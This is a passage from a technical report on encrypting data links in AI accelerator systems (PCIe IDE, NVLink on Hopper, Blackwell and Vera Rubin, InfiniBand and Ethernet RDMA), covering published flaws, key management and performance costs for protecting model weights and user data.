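The processor, the accelerator and their firmware and drivers all have to support IDE and TDISP. Any PCIe switch between them must be able to forward IDE traffic without decrypting it. Intel calls its support for these standards TDX Connect, and AMD calls its support SEV-TIO.

Much of the hardware arrived before the software. Intel said in 2025 that its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect and that Nvidia planned matching support on Blackwell. But Intel was still showing TDX Connect as a preview at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026.

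Linux gained PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, according to Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026). That was only the beginning. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, lists four phases of the work:

1. Encrypt the PCIe link.
2. Let a virtual machine lock and accept a device.
3. Give the device direct access to private memory.
4. Add full attestation of the device.

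Kardashevskiy submitted patches for the second phase on AMD processors in February 2026. In April, developers were still discussing one of the changes, which stops Linux from forcing TDISP devices to use staging buffers. One participant, quoted by Kardashevskiy (2026) in *dma/swiotlb*, wanted TDISP devices to keep access to shared memory too, because otherwise they would need extra copying to take in encrypted data. Some staging buffers may therefore remain.

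Intel's support was less advanced. Xu (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, submitted patches in March that covered only link encryption, and called the plan to include them in Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". In June, the maintainers accepted some groundwork into a development branch, adding a virtual device that represents Intel's security manager to Linux (Gao (2026), in *coco/tdx-host*).

Nvidia's documents are inconsistent about whether TDISP and IDE are already available on Blackwell. The August 2025 white paper describes them as an available alternative in one place and a future option in another. Gu and colleagues later found that the notes for driver 590 listed only staging buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Nvidia's test with the newer driver 595 probably used staging buffers too, because the host ran Linux 6.17, which predates the standard kernel's support for link encryption.

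In mid-2026, the complete hardware path was therefore still limited to previews and patches. A customer who buys a confidential Blackwell server late in the year should assume it uses staging buffers unless the supplier can show otherwise.

### Three flaws in IDE

In December 2025, PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, disclosed three flaws in the IDE standard. Four Intel employees had found them, according to The Hacker News (2025). They don't reveal the key, but they could make a receiver accept genuine encrypted data at the wrong time or in the wrong place:

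- **Forbidden IDE Reordering.** A missing check lets an attacker change the order of packets without detection, so the receiver may process old data.
- **Completion Timeout Redirection.** Each read request has a number, and the reply carries the same number. If a reply takes too long, the requester gives up and may reuse the number. An attacker who holds back the first reply could then deliver it as the answer to a later request.
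- **Delayed Posted Redirection.** An attacker holds back a write until the system has assigned the device to a different virtual machine. If the system hasn't fully cleared the old traffic or changed the key, the write takes effect in the new one.

AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) gives each flaw a severity score of 1.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs extensive access to the machine. The low score is less reassuring for customers who want IDE to protect against a technician or operator with such access.

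The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) lists Intel and AMD as affected and Nvidia as unaffected. It lists the status of 19 of the 25 organizations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as unknown. An unaffected GPU may still be at risk if the processor at the other end of the link is affected.

PCI-SIG has issued corrections, and manufacturers need to apply them through firmware or hardware updates. Operating systems and applications may not detect an attack, because IDE works below them. A virtual machine should therefore check that the processor and the accelerator both have corrected firmware before it accepts a device.

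## Protecting NVLink and other links inside a rack

PCIe encryption protects weights on their way from the host to a GPU. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink instead, where protection depends on the GPU's generation. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 send this data in plaintext. Blackwell can encrypt it among up to eight GPUs, and Nvidia says its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects it across a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

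### Hopper's eight-GPU mode

A standard Hopper server has eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic between the GPUs. Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode assigns all twelve chips to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic over PCIe, using staging buffers, but not over NVLink. When Nvidia announced the mode's general availability with driver version 570, it listed removing NVLink encryption as a way to improve performance.

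The mode relies on isolation instead. According to Nvidia's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support*, the virtual machine has exclusive use of the switches, so another customer's program can't send or receive anything through them. The customer can also request attestation reports from both the switches and the GPUs, which makes it harder for an operator to install altered switch firmware unnoticed. Neither measure protects against someone who attaches a probe to the wires.

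During inference with tensor parallelism, a probe would mainly collect users' data. During training with sharded weights, it could collect the weights themselves, because each of the eight GPUs fetches the other seven-eighths of the model at every step. If that traffic is spread evenly over the GPU's 18 links, a tap on one link captures about 5 percent of the model. A compromised switch would expose much more, since each of the four switches handles about a quarter of the traffic.

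### How hard is it to tap NVLink?

A customer asked on Nvidia's developer forum whether a physical attacker could read this traffic. The reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that one could, but listed three practical obstacles:

1. NVLink is proprietary, so the protocol analyzers that can record and decode it are probably hard to obtain.
2. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach one.
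3. The attachment might disturb the signal enough to slow the system or corrupt data, which the user might notice.

The reply also said that the mode deliberately trades some security for performance, because customers wanted it.

The scarcity of analyzers wouldn't stop a state for long. Nvidia presumably has equipment for testing its own links, and a spy could steal it or bribe someone with access to it. An attacker could also record the raw signal and work out the format later, practicing on their own server.

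Modifying the board takes skill and time, but a saboteur could do it before the server is delivered. Replacing the board after delivery is riskier, because the new switches would have different identities, and an operator who keeps a register of known chips, including the switches, would notice.

A more serious obstacle to tapping the link is that a probe disturbs the signal. Each pair of NVLink wires on a Hopper GPU carries about 100 gigabits per second, about 20 times as much as each DDR5 memory wire that TEE.fail tapped with a homemade probe. A crude tap at that speed would probably break the link. A better one might cause only occasional errors, which the link corrects by resending packets, so the attack would look like a slightly unreliable cable or board. To detect it, the operator would have to monitor error counts closely and investigate small changes.

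Together, these obstacles are a reasonable defense against a technician who has an hour alone with a server, but they are much less convincing against the state attacker that the SL5 draft plans for. TEE.fail's cheap probe also suggests that defenders shouldn't rely on attack equipment being expensive. Nvidia doesn't claim to stop a state attacker. In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that connections such as PCIe and memory should resist probes, but they exclude sophisticated physical attacks.

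### Encrypting into another GPU's staging buffer

Hopper could encrypt traffic between GPUs without special circuits in NVLink, by using the same kind of staging buffer as PCIe. In confidential mode, a firewall keeps each GPU out of the others' protected memory, so GPU A can't simply write its results where GPU B needs them. A transfer would take four steps:

1. A copy engine in GPU A encrypts the data with a key that A shares with B.
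2. It writes the ciphertext and authentication tag over NVLink to a staging buffer in B's unprotected memory.
3. GPU A signals that the data is ready.
4. A copy engine in GPU B checks the tag, decrypts the data and writes it to B's protected memory.

The switches and wires would then carry only ciphertext. But ordinary communication programs let one GPU read and write another's memory directly, often during computation. With staging buffers, every exchange becomes a separate job for the copy engines, and each GPU has to write and read the data an extra time.

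The delay is worst when a model generates text one token at a time, because the messages are small and very frequent. A ring all-reduce among eight GPUs takes 14 steps, and the hypothetical trillion-weight model needs 200 all-reduces per token, for a total of 2,800 steps in a row. If encryption added 10 microseconds to each step, every token would take 28 milliseconds longer, and a model's output would fall from 50 tokens per second to about 21. Software can use methods with fewer steps for short messages, but the penalty would still be large, which makes Nvidia's decision to drop the encryption easier to understand.

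### Blackwell's encryption circuits

Blackwell's NVLink has its own circuits that encrypt and decrypt data at close to full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Programs don't have to stage the data first, and anyone tapping the wires should see only ciphertext. Nvidia says the encryption also places the switches outside the trusted computing base, the set of components a customer has to trust. On Hopper, that set includes four switches and all the wiring.

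Software support arrived after the hardware. In August 2025, Nvidia's driver 580 allowed only one confidential Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. A user in the forum thread who gave a confidential virtual machine eight GPUs found that NVLink didn't appear. Nvidia added support for the multi-GPU mode to its attestation tools in October 2025, before the driver for it was released. The thread ends with a user reporting that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption on driver 590. The cloud company Corvex completed a production deployment on March 3, 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*. General use of the feature therefore seems to have begun between October 2025 and March 2026. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software later added the B300, a newer Blackwell GPU.

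Nvidia abbreviates the mode as MPT, which almost certainly stands for multi-GPU passthrough. Passthrough means giving a virtual machine direct control of a whole GPU. Nvidia's white paper calls the Blackwell mode "Multiple GPU Pass-Through", and its release notes use SPT for "Single GPU Passthrough". *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* instead expands MPT as "Multi-Party Trust".

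The mode works only within one server. Nvidia's setup guide for confidential containers tells operators to assign every GPU and switch in the server to the same virtual machine, and says that protecting only some of the GPUs isn't supported. A customer who needs two linked GPUs therefore has to take all eight. The limit of eight excludes racks such as the GB300 NVL72, in which 72 Blackwell GPUs share one NVLink network. Those racks also use Nvidia's Grace processors, while the mode requires an Intel or AMD processor with confidential computing, according to the white paper.

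Most of the evidence that the encryption works as described comes from Nvidia. The benchmark paper measured the encryption's speed but assumed it was secure. Gu and colleagues could examine the H100's PCIe traffic by reading staging buffers from the hypervisor. NVLink traffic never passes through the host's memory, so a similar check would need a tap on the wires or a modified switch.

### Unanswered questions about the keys

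Nvidia's white paper and setup guide don't explain how the NVLink keys work. Much of the security depends on the details:

| Question | What the two documents establish | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the keys? | Nothing specific to NVLink | If the driver does, an intruder who controls the virtual machine's kernel could copy them |
| Does each pair of GPUs have its own key? | Nothing | If all eight share a key, extracting it from one GPU exposes the traffic of all of them |
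| Can the switches decrypt? | Apparently not, since they are outside the trusted system | A switch with keys would need the same protection as a GPU |
| How do the keys change? | The software replaces AES keys automatically, but the white paper doesn't say whether this includes NVLink's | Each key can safely protect only a limited amount of data |

The number of keys also affects how long each one lasts. At a risk of 2<sup>−32</sup>, a key that encrypts everything one B200 sends at full speed lasts about two hours. If all eight GPUs used the same key, it would last 15 minutes. If each GPU had a separate key for each of the other seven and sent them equal amounts of data, each key would last about 14 hours.

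Some of the answers may be in Nvidia's open-source driver code, which helped Gu and colleagues identify the H100's 44 PCIe session keys. But if the GPUs' firmware creates the NVLink keys, the driver code may reveal little, because most of the firmware is closed. A customer with very valuable weights should ask Nvidia for the key design before relying on it.

### Switches that copy and add

Encryption conflicts with a feature of Nvidia's NVSwitch that speeds up collective operations. The switch can send one GPU's data to many others (multicast), and it can add numbers from several GPUs and return the total. If the switch doesn't do the additions, the GPUs have to, which occupies processors that could be running the model.

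End-to-end encryption prevents a switch from adding the data that GPUs send it, because the sum of two AES-GCM ciphertexts isn't the ciphertext of the sum. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) explains that Blackwell's switches are outside the trust boundary, so Nvidia turns multicast off in confidential mode. All-reduces then fall back to encrypted transfers between pairs of GPUs.

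A switch can in principle copy packets without decrypting them, if the keys and packet format allow it. If GPU 1 encrypts a packet with a key it shares only with GPU 2, GPU 3 can't decrypt a copy. If the authentication tag covers the destination, changing the destination on each copy makes the tag invalid. The two ends may also count packets to determine the nonce, and an extra packet from a multicast could make their counts differ. A design could solve these problems with one key per sender, a group address and separate counters for multicast. Blackwell's block on multicast is consistent with pairwise keys, but doesn't prove that Nvidia uses them. Nvidia may have disabled copying only because the same feature also does the adding.

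The loss also affects some routines that use multicast for only a small part of their work, because the software disables the whole routine when multicast isn't available. One such routine combines an all-reduce with the next step of the model. Nvidia changed SGLang, a popular program for running language models, to use ordinary shared GPU memory in this routine so that it works in confidential mode. Expert parallelism loses little, because each GPU sends different data to different destinations and there is nothing for the switch to copy or add.

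Verma and Drean contrast this with Hopper, where the switches are inside the trust boundary, and give the loss of multicast as one reason Blackwell slows down more than Hopper in confidential mode. But Nvidia's notes for driver 580 list six multicast functions that don't work in Hopper's eight-GPU mode either, so trusting the switches was not enough to keep multicast working in that release. Later drivers may have restored these functions.

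A future confidential mode could allow in-network addition by giving the switches keys, but the customer would then have to trust the switches again. In a rack shared by several customers, the switches would also need to keep each customer's sums separate and erase their buffers when a GPU is reassigned to another customer.

### Adding numbers without reading them

Homomorphic encryption is a different solution that allows calculations on encrypted data. General-purpose versions are far too slow for running large models, but an all-reduce usually needs only addition, which a simple method can handle.

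In the earlier example, where two chips have partial results of 10 and 7, masks let the switch add the numbers without exposing either one or their total. All arithmetic is modulo 256. Both chips use a shared secret key and a counter to compute the same two random-looking masks, 200 and 150. Chip A sends 10 + 200 = 210, and chip B sends 7 + 150 = 157. The switch adds these and gets 111 (367 − 256). Both chips can compute the sum of the masks, which is 94 (350 − 256), so they subtract it from 111 and get 17.

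In a group of 72 chips, each chip would have to compute 72 masks to decrypt a result. The chips can avoid this by letting most of the masks cancel. The first chip adds only its own mask, and every other chip adds its own mask and subtracts the one before it. In the example, chip B would send 7 + 150 − 200, which is 213 modulo 256. The switch's total is then 167, and subtracting the last mask, 150, again leaves 17. Only the last mask remains in the total, however many chips take part. The masks must never repeat, for the same reason that AES-GCM needs unique nonces.

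In 2023, Marcin Chrapek, Mikhail Khalilov and Torsten Hoefler built HEAR, a system of this kind that encrypts all-reduces on both whole and floating-point numbers. Floating-point numbers are harder to encrypt because computers round them. If a number format keeps only three digits, adding the mask 456 to the value 0.123 gives 456, and subtracting the mask then gives zero.

Chips could convert their numbers to integers before the switch adds them, but this might cancel out the savings in traffic. With eight chips, each chip sends 1.75 times its data in a ring all-reduce, but sends its data only once if the switch does the adding. If two-byte activations become four-byte integers, each chip sends twice the original amount to the switch, which is more than it would send in the ring.

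Masking also doesn't detect tampering. An attacker who adds 5 to the encrypted total changes the result from 17 to 22, and an ordinary AES-GCM tag can't reveal this because it covers one sender's message, not the sum. To detect this, the chips could share a secret multiplier, such as 3, and also send a masked, tripled copy of each value. The switch adds the copies separately, and their total should be 3 × 17, or 51. An attacker who doesn't know the multiplier can't adjust both totals consistently, at least with the very large numbers a real system would use. A separate check for every value would double the traffic, so one check would have to cover many values.

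An accelerator's AES circuits could generate the masks, but the sender would need to add them instead of XORing them, and the switch would need to handle the new number format and the checks. The approach is promising for gradients, which are sent in large batches. For now, it is a research idea for NVLink, and Blackwell's point-to-point fallback is the practical option.

### Vera Rubin's protected rack

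Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. Nvidia describes them and their interconnects as a single security domain that protects models, training data and prompts. An Nvidia article republished by the technology reseller WWT calls this the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus and the whole NVLink network.

These descriptions are consistent with two different designs. If the security domain includes the switches, the switches might decrypt data and sum it, and the customer would have to trust them. If the switches are outside the domain, as on Blackwell, they would carry only ciphertext.

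Managing keys is also harder across a rack than in one server. On Blackwell, all eight GPUs belong to one virtual machine, whose driver can communicate with each of them. Vera Rubin's GPUs are attached to 36 processors, so a service has to verify that all 108 processors and GPUs are genuine and belong to the same customer before any of them share keys. WWT lists NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 terabytes per second, twice the B200's combined rate for sending and receiving. Each GPU would therefore need roughly twice the encryption throughput, and a key used for all its outgoing traffic would reach the 2<sup>−32</sup> risk level in about an hour.

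Working Vera Rubin hardware exists, but it is less clear whether customers can turn on protection for the whole rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro among the manufacturers in full-scale production, and Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, presents Nvidia's measurements on working systems from August. Nvidia's product page describes rack-wide protection in the present tense but gives no driver version or release date. Blackwell's NVLink encryption also needed software that came later, so a buyer should check the release notes for the rack-wide mode before planning to use it.

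Nvidia also offers confidential bare metal, in which an AI company runs and checks dedicated machines itself and doesn't have to trust the infrastructure provider. A rack that serves only one company would be simpler to protect than a shared one, because the switches wouldn't have to separate different customers' traffic.

### UALink, TPUs and Trainium

The specification for UALink, the open alternative to NVLink, includes encryption. The first version encrypts data end to end between accelerators, so the switches don't need keys, but later additions let switches compute on data. UALink supports up to 1,024 accelerators in one group. If each pair in a full group had its own key, each accelerator would need 1,023 keys and the group would have 523,776 in total.

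An open specification lets outside experts look for design flaws, which they can't easily do with NVLink. But it doesn't guarantee that every product is secure. A security module can leave out authentication, for example, so buyers need to check what the accelerators on both ends of a link implement.

Google's recent large TPU systems instead link each chip directly to six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges are joined. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. In a block of 64 chips, four along each side, a message to the farthest chip crosses six links and passes through five other chips. With link-by-link encryption, all five would have access to the plaintext.

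This layout avoids the conflict over in-network addition, because the TPUs do the adding themselves. Google's optical switches, which join blocks of chips into larger systems, redirect light with mirrors, so they would work equally well with encrypted data. They can also physically separate the chips of different customers, which Google's engineers have described as a security benefit, but that separation doesn't protect against someone tapping the fiber with a splitter. Google doesn't appear to have published any description of encryption on these links.

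Amazon's Trainium2 chips also connect directly to their neighbors over a link called NeuronLink. AWS wrote in 2024 that Trainium2 would offer secure communications between devices as part of an end-to-end encrypted system. AWS doesn't appear to have published the cipher, the key arrangement or an independent test.

| Link | Is the traffic encrypted? | Does the customer have to trust the switches? |
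|---|---|---|
| NVLink, eight Hopper GPUs | No | Yes |
| NVLink, up to eight Blackwell GPUs | Yes, according to Nvidia | No |
| NVLink, Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes, according to VentureBeat, but availability is unclear | Unclear |
| UALink | Yes, if the product implements it | Not for end-to-end traffic |
| Google's TPU links | No public description found | The optical switches only redirect light, but chips along the path forward data |
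| AWS NeuronLink, Trainium2 | AWS announced secure communications without details | Chips are linked directly, and their role in encryption is unclear |

Google and AWS design their own chips and run the data centers that house them, so they can restrict physical access more tightly than a company that sells servers to others. That may be enough to protect their own models. An outside customer who wants protection from the cloud provider has to trust the provider's claims about the security of these links. On Blackwell, the customer can at least check the GPUs' attestation and confirm that confidential mode is on.

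## Protecting InfiniBand and Ethernet between servers

Blackwell's NVLink encryption works only inside one eight-GPU server. Data for another server has to pass through a network card and cross the scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet. Current network cards can encrypt Ethernet traffic in hardware, but apparently not native InfiniBand traffic. On either network, the data must first get from the accelerator to the card, and Nvidia's confidential mode blocks the direct route.

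### Writing to another server's memory

On an ordinary connection, the operating system at each end handles the packets. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that this can become a bottleneck for AI training at hundreds of gigabits per second. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids it by letting a network card read or write another machine's memory without that machine's processor. Suppose a program on server A has to write activations into server B's memory:

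1. A program on server B registers an area of memory with B's network card and gets back a number called a remote key, or R_Key.
2. It sends the R_Key and the memory address to the program on server A.
3. Server A's card reads the activations from A's memory and sends them in packets that also contain the address and the R_Key.
4. Server B's card checks the R_Key and writes the activations to that address.

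In GPU clusters, the cards can read and write the GPUs' memory directly in the same way. Nvidia calls this GPUDirect RDMA.

InfiniBand was built around RDMA and has its own cards, cables and switches. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) carries the same kind of messages over Ethernet. RoCE v2 puts them inside ordinary internet packets, so routers can forward them and the usual internet encryption protocols can protect them. Those protocols don't support native InfiniBand packets, which have a different format.

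### Keys that don't encrypt

InfiniBand has many numbers called keys, but Nvidia's security guide describes them as access tokens with no role in cryptography. The main ones are:

| Key | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Management key (M_Key) | Who may change the settings of a card or switch |
| Partition key (P_Key) | Which machines may exchange packets |
| Queue key (Q_Key) | Who may send messages to a receiver without first setting up a connection |
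| Remote memory key (R_Key) | Which connections may read or write an area of memory from another machine |
| Local memory key (L_Key) | Which memory a program may use on its own machine |

A partition key has 16 bits. Fifteen identify the partition, and the other shows whether the machine is a full member or a limited one that may communicate only with full members. The partition, queue and remote memory keys travel unencrypted in the same packets as the data. Anyone who taps a cable can therefore read the activations and copy the keys needed to send false packets.

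Nvidia's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* presents the tokens as an alternative to cryptographically protecting every byte, which can slow a network down. The tokens do work against a different attacker, an intruder with administrator rights on one server, who can't turn the checks off because cards and switches perform them in hardware. The checks also stop customers in separate partitions from reaching each other's machines.

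That isolation depends on hardware that hasn't been compromised. The same post says that each device's built-in identity number makes impersonation nearly impossible, but Nvidia's longer guide says that the number is stored in the card's flash memory, and that a compromised card could report another card's number or pretend to be a switch. Nvidia recommends giving the subnet manager, the software that configures the network, a fixed list of which device belongs on which port. The list would expose a card on the wrong port, but probably not a tampered replacement that reports the expected number from the expected port.

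### ReDMArk's attacks

Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021), in *ReDMArk*, showed that these protections fail in practice. They injected packets while impersonating a legitimate sender, accessed memory without authorization and disrupted other users' connections. Diamond (2022), in *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption*, an Air Force thesis, summarizes the ten vulnerabilities they found and the four kinds of attacker they considered:

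- a customer who legitimately rents another machine on the network
- an intruder with full control of a machine, who can fabricate packets
- someone on the path, who controls a switch or has tapped a cable
- an attacker whose malware, already on the victim's machine, uses RDMA to send out data

The malware case is particularly relevant to model theft. Once the malware has opened an RDMA connection, the attacker can read the victim's memory without involving the victim's processor, so monitoring software running there may not detect this.

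Rothenberger and colleagues proposed eight countermeasures that operators could adopt without new hardware. One is to choose R_Keys at random, which makes them harder to guess. An attacker on the network path can still read the keys, so stopping that attacker requires encryption and authentication.

### sRDMA and its cost

The same group at ETH Zurich had already designed a system that provides both. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) moves the cryptography into the network card. A program gives the card a symmetric key for a connection and chooses whether the card authenticates only the header, authenticates the whole packet, or also encrypts the data.

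InfiniBand's 24-bit packet numbers repeat too quickly to serve as nonces on their own. In a later talk about sRDMA, Taranov (2021) calculated that a card sending 200 million packets per second reuses them after about 80 milliseconds. sRDMA therefore keeps a 64-bit counter at both ends, but each packet still carries only the last 24 bits. The receiver works out the rest from the packets that have already arrived.

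The card can save memory by deriving each connection's key from one master key and the two ends' addresses and connection numbers. With 100,000 connections, this replaces 1.6 megabytes of stored keys with 16 bytes, although the counters still need a megabyte. According to Taranov, sRDMA adds a 16-byte header to each packet, half of what IPsec adds.

Taranov and colleagues report that sRDMA ran at the network's full speed and increased latency by less than 9 percent. Their test card, a Broadcom model with eight Arm processor cores, had two 25-gigabit ports, so the result is weak evidence about cards that run at 800 gigabits per second. According to Diamond, much of the prototype's work was moving data around inside the card, and dedicated packet-processing circuits could reduce that.

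### Can current InfiniBand hardware encrypt?

sRDMA would work on native InfiniBand, but it needs support in the cards at both ends, and Nvidia doesn't list it as a feature of its current ones. The manual for Nvidia's ConnectX-8, a card that supports both InfiniBand and Ethernet, lists encryption circuits for IPsec and PSP. The Nvidia (2025) datasheet adds MACsec. For the newer ConnectX-9, Nvidia lists IPsec, PSP and TLS.

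IPsec and PSP protect internet packets, MACsec protects Ethernet frames, and TLS normally protects a program's internet connections, so none of them fits native InfiniBand. Taranov and Diamond both state that IPsec can't protect it. No feature that Nvidia lists for its cards would encrypt native InfiniBand traffic, though Nvidia doesn't say outright that the cards can't.

Nvidia's recent security work also concentrates on access control. In 2026 it introduced ready-made security profiles for InfiniBand clusters of up to 10,000 GPUs. Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Quantum InfiniBand Automates Security for 10K GPUs* reports that the profiles set up partition keys, management keys and device identity checks, but doesn't mention traffic encryption.

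An InfiniBand customer could have the host's processor encrypt the data before the card sends it. Taranov objects that this gives up much of the benefit of RDMA, because the processor has to handle all the data again. The card also couldn't recognize an old packet resent by an attacker, and would write it to memory. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) put AES encryption for RDMA into a programmable switch instead, but the cable between the server and the switch still carries plaintext.

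A simpler solution is to use Ethernet. ConnectX-8 runs on either network, although the operator would also need Ethernet switches.

### MACsec for one hop

MACsec encrypts an Ethernet link between two neighboring devices, such as a server and its switch. It hides everything in the frame, including the IP addresses and the R_Key, except the hardware addresses of the two devices and its own header. MACsec encrypts each link separately, so the operator has to trust every switch on the path.

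Two devices that use MACsec usually start with a secret that an administrator has installed on both. One device creates a session key and sends it to the other, encrypted with AES key wrap, the method that HSMs use. MACsec's original packet counter has 32 bits. A card sending 4-kilobyte packets at 800 gigabits per second would exhaust that counter in about three minutes, so fast links need the 64-bit version.

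### IPsec between hosts

IPsec can encrypt packets end to end between two servers, so the switches along the path handle only ciphertext and routing addresses. The servers normally agree on keys through a Diffie–Hellman exchange and verify each other with certificates or a shared secret. Each server's network card can then do all the encryption.

Diamond tested this with RoCE v2 on Nvidia's BlueField-2, a 100-gigabit card, and measured nearly 86 gigabits per second. Newer cards should be much faster. Nvidia claimed in its slides at Hot Chips (2025), a chip-design conference, that ConnectX-8 encrypts at the network's full speed.

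Taranov points out that IPsec fits RDMA poorly. IPsec applies its rules to IP addresses and has no information about individual RDMA connections, so it can't protect two programs on the same server separately as naturally as sRDMA can. The operating system also manages those rules, so an intruder who controls the operating system may be able to copy the session keys or turn encryption off.

### PSP and keys derived in the card

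Google designed PSP for its own data centers, where a server may have a very large number of connections, and published it in 2022. It reduces the number of keys a card has to store:

1. The receiving card combines a master key, which never leaves the card, with a 32-bit number to derive a key for one connection.
2. Software on the receiving server sends the derived key and the number to the other server over a connection that is already secure.
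3. The sending card encrypts its packets with that key and puts the number in each packet's header.
4. The receiving card reads the number and derives the same key again.

With PSP, the receiving card doesn't need to store a key for each connection. It keeps two master keys, so it can start using a new one while packets that use the old one are still arriving. PSP also leaves an outer port number readable, which lets switches spread connections over several paths.

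PSP doesn't meet the forum proposal's requirement that software never handle a key. The master key stays in hardware, but the key for each connection passes through software on both servers. An intruder with administrator rights could copy that key and use it to decrypt the connection's traffic captured by a tap elsewhere.

In a related criticism, speakers at Coseners (2026), a British networking workshop, said that PSP and IPsec both lack TLS's guarantees between applications. Their alternative, SMT, encrypts each message separately. It puts a unique message number in the upper bits of the record counter, so messages can arrive in any order without repeating a nonce.

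### Ultra Ethernet's secure domains

Ultra Ethernet is an industry effort to adapt Ethernet to AI clusters. Its 2025 specification defines its own packet format but, like PSP, has the network card derive the keys.

Its optional security layer groups network endpoints into secure domains, such as all the cards working on one training job. A management service gives every member the same domain key, and the cards derive separate keys from it for different senders.

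The domain key is a shared master secret, so a thief who extracts it from one card can decrypt the whole domain's traffic. Operators can limit the damage by creating a new domain for every job and keeping customers in separate domains.

| Method | Who can read the data on the way | Bytes added per packet | How the two ends get a key | Listed for Nvidia's cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Every switch | 24 to 32 | From a secret installed at both ends | Some ConnectX-8 models |
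| IPsec | Nobody between the hosts | 34 to 37, or 54 to 77 with a second internet header | Key agreement between the hosts | ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 |
| PSP | Nobody between the hosts | 40 | The receiving card derives it and software delivers it | ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 |
| Ultra Ethernet security | Only holders of the domain key | A 16-byte tag and a header | A management service distributes a domain key | Neither |

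Nvidia's manual for one version of the ConnectX-8 includes MACsec while the main manual omits it, so a buyer should check the exact model.

The extra bytes matter less here than on NVLink, because RDMA packets can be much larger. PSP's 40 bytes add 1 percent to a 4-kilobyte packet. Diamond warns that IPsec can add more than 100 bytes to a packet, which may then be split or dropped if it exceeds the network's size limit. Operators have to allow for the extra bytes when they set the packet size.

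Keys also last longer than on NVLink. A single key protecting everything an 800-gigabit card sent would reach the 2<sup>−32</sup> risk level in about 18 hours, compared with two hours for a B200's NVLink traffic.

### Encrypting in the card or in the accelerator

All four methods normally run in the network card, which is separate from the accelerator. Slides from NetDev, a Linux networking conference, show a typical path in which data crosses PCIe to an Octeon card, which encrypts it with MACsec. A technician with a PCIe probe could record all the data before the card encrypts it. PCIe's own link encryption, IDE, could protect the data on this link, but both devices would have to support it.

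The card also handles plaintext, so the customer has to trust it. Many network cards are small computers. BlueField-2, for example, has eight Arm cores and runs Linux. Diamond notes that programs on the card can process and modify traffic before it reaches the host. In a cloud, the provider usually controls that software, so encryption in the card still defeats a cable tap but gives little protection from the provider.

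ConnectX-8 makes this trust more important because it contains a PCIe switch. In servers that connect GPUs through it, a compromised card might also have access to the GPUs' traffic with the host. Customers can at least check the firmware of the newer cards, since Nvidia lists SPDM attestation for ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9.

If the accelerator encrypts the data, the network card only forwards ciphertext. A thief would then gain much less from tapping PCIe or compromising the card or a switch. This design also works on native InfiniBand, because the card and switches need only the packet headers, and it matches the SL5 draft's rule that data be encrypted at its origin. The encryption circuits would be fairly small because an 800-gigabit network carries a ninth as much data as a B200's NVLink. Four of the pipelined AES circuits described earlier could keep up in each direction.

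Accelerator encryption doesn't protect the RDMA headers, which the network card handles. An attacker on the path could still change an address, replay a packet or overwrite ciphertext in the receiver's memory. The receiving accelerator therefore has to check the authentication tag and the counter before it uses any data. With those checks, the attacker can interrupt the job but can't insert false gradients. As on NVLink, encryption also prevents switches from adding up the chips' data.

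### The detour in confidential mode

Nvidia's current GPUs can't use either design for direct transfers in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that the mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA completely, so the data has to go through the processors at both ends. To keep it encrypted throughout, the system would work roughly as follows:

1. GPU A encrypts the data and writes it to a staging buffer in its host's memory.
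2. The confidential virtual machine on that host decrypts the data, then encrypts it again under a key it shares with the virtual machine on the other host.
3. The network cards carry the ciphertext between the hosts.
4. The second virtual machine decrypts the data, encrypts it for GPU B and writes it to another staging buffer.
5. GPU B fetches the data and decrypts it.

The customer doesn't have to trust the network cards, and the network can be InfiniBand or Ethernet. But the system encrypts the same data three times, and the plaintext also exists in both hosts' memory, protected by the processor memory encryption that TEE.fail attacked. If the software skips the second encryption in step 2, the network carries plaintext even though both GPUs are in confidential mode.

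The detour is also slow because the processor encrypts or decrypts only about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, a tenth of what an 800-gigabit card can carry. If 64 GPUs share one copy of the hypothetical trillion-weight model, each has about 31 gigabytes of gradients and sends nearly twice that amount in a ring all-reduce among many copies. This takes about 0.6 seconds per training step at the network's full speed, but at least 6 seconds through the processors unless the software can overlap part of the transfer with computation.

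### Splitting prompts from answers

The same restriction affects a common way of serving models. Processing a prompt requires a lot of computation, while generating an answer depends mainly on memory speed, so operators often give the two jobs to different machines. The first machine processes the prompt and sends the second its KV cache, a store of intermediate results for every token. The second machine needs this cache to continue the text. The cache is sensitive because it encodes the user's whole prompt.

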